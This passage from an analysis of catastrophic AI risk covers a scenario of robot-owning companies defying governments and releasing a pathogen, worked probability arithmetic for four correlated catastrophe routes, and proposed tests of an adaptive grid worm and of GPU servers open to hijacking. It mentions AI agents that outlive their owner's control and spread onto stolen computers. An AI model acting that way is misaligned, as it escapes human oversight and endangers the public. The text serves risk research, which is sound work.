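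Self-sufficient factories would remove much of this protection. Critch and Tsimerman imagine that by 2029, robotics companies own fleets of robots that can mine materials and build more robots. One company destroys a foreign state's spy drones and launches an unauthorised counterattack abroad. When its government tries to control it, the company responds with a covert cyberattack. Similar conflicts break out between other companies and their governments. Eventually, a desperate company releases a biological weapon and keeps the vaccine for its staff.

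The robots in this story always obey their owners, who disobey the state. This fits the view that people decide how far an operation goes, and it suggests that a government should worry about who can give its machines orders as well as whether the machines obey. The pathogen causes most of the deaths, so even here the robot forces do not cause the catastrophe by fighting.

### Adding up the routes

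Suppose each of the four routes has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe over some period. This and all the following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has reliable estimates. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. If all four always happen together, the chance is 1 per cent.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the routes share causes. An AI arms race could lead governments to automate retaliation, release agents that copy themselves and neglect ways of switching them off. Suppose that such a race has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and that each of the four routes has a 20 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe if it does and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall. But if the routes are independent once the race has begun, the chance of at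 least one catastrophe is 0.05 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 3 per cent. Adding the four individual chances would give 4 per cent, because futures with more than one catastrophe would be counted more than once.

Adding can also give too low a total, because one route can set off another. An agent that kept running after its owner lost control of it might black out part of a country for a week, far short of the threshold. If the government blamed a nuclear-armed rival, the blackout could start a war. An analyst who studied surviving agents and nuclear escalation separately could miss this possibility. Kempkey and colleagues describe both problems in their study of conflict, and flag the shared causes without trying to calculate which effect is larger.

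Shared causes also affect what a government should do first. In the example, making one of the four routes impossible would reduce the total risk from about 3 per cent to 2.4 per cent, while halving the chance of the arms race would reduce the total to about 1.5 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues therefore prioritise factors that appear on several routes, such as the time leaders have to decide and the spread of advanced AI to more countries and groups.

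### Tests of the largest uncertainties

Researchers can't safely test a global catastrophe, but they could test the steps toward one that have the least evidence. They could release an adaptive worm on an isolated network containing a working replica of a power system, with professional defenders on duty and engineers able to operate the equipment by hand. They would measure how many new copies each copy made, how long customers would have gone without power, and how much equipment the worm damaged beyond repair. If engineers restored most of the supply within days while the worm was still adapting, an infrastructure catastrophe would look much less likely. If the worm regularly destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, manual operation would no longer be a strong reason to doubt that such a catastrophe could happen.

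Researchers could also estimate how many servers on the internet have suitable GPUs and known security flaws, without breaking into any of them. A small number would limit how far a surviving agent could spread on stolen computers, though it could still rent more. Researchers should repeat the estimate every few months, because models are getting smaller and more companies are installing GPUs.
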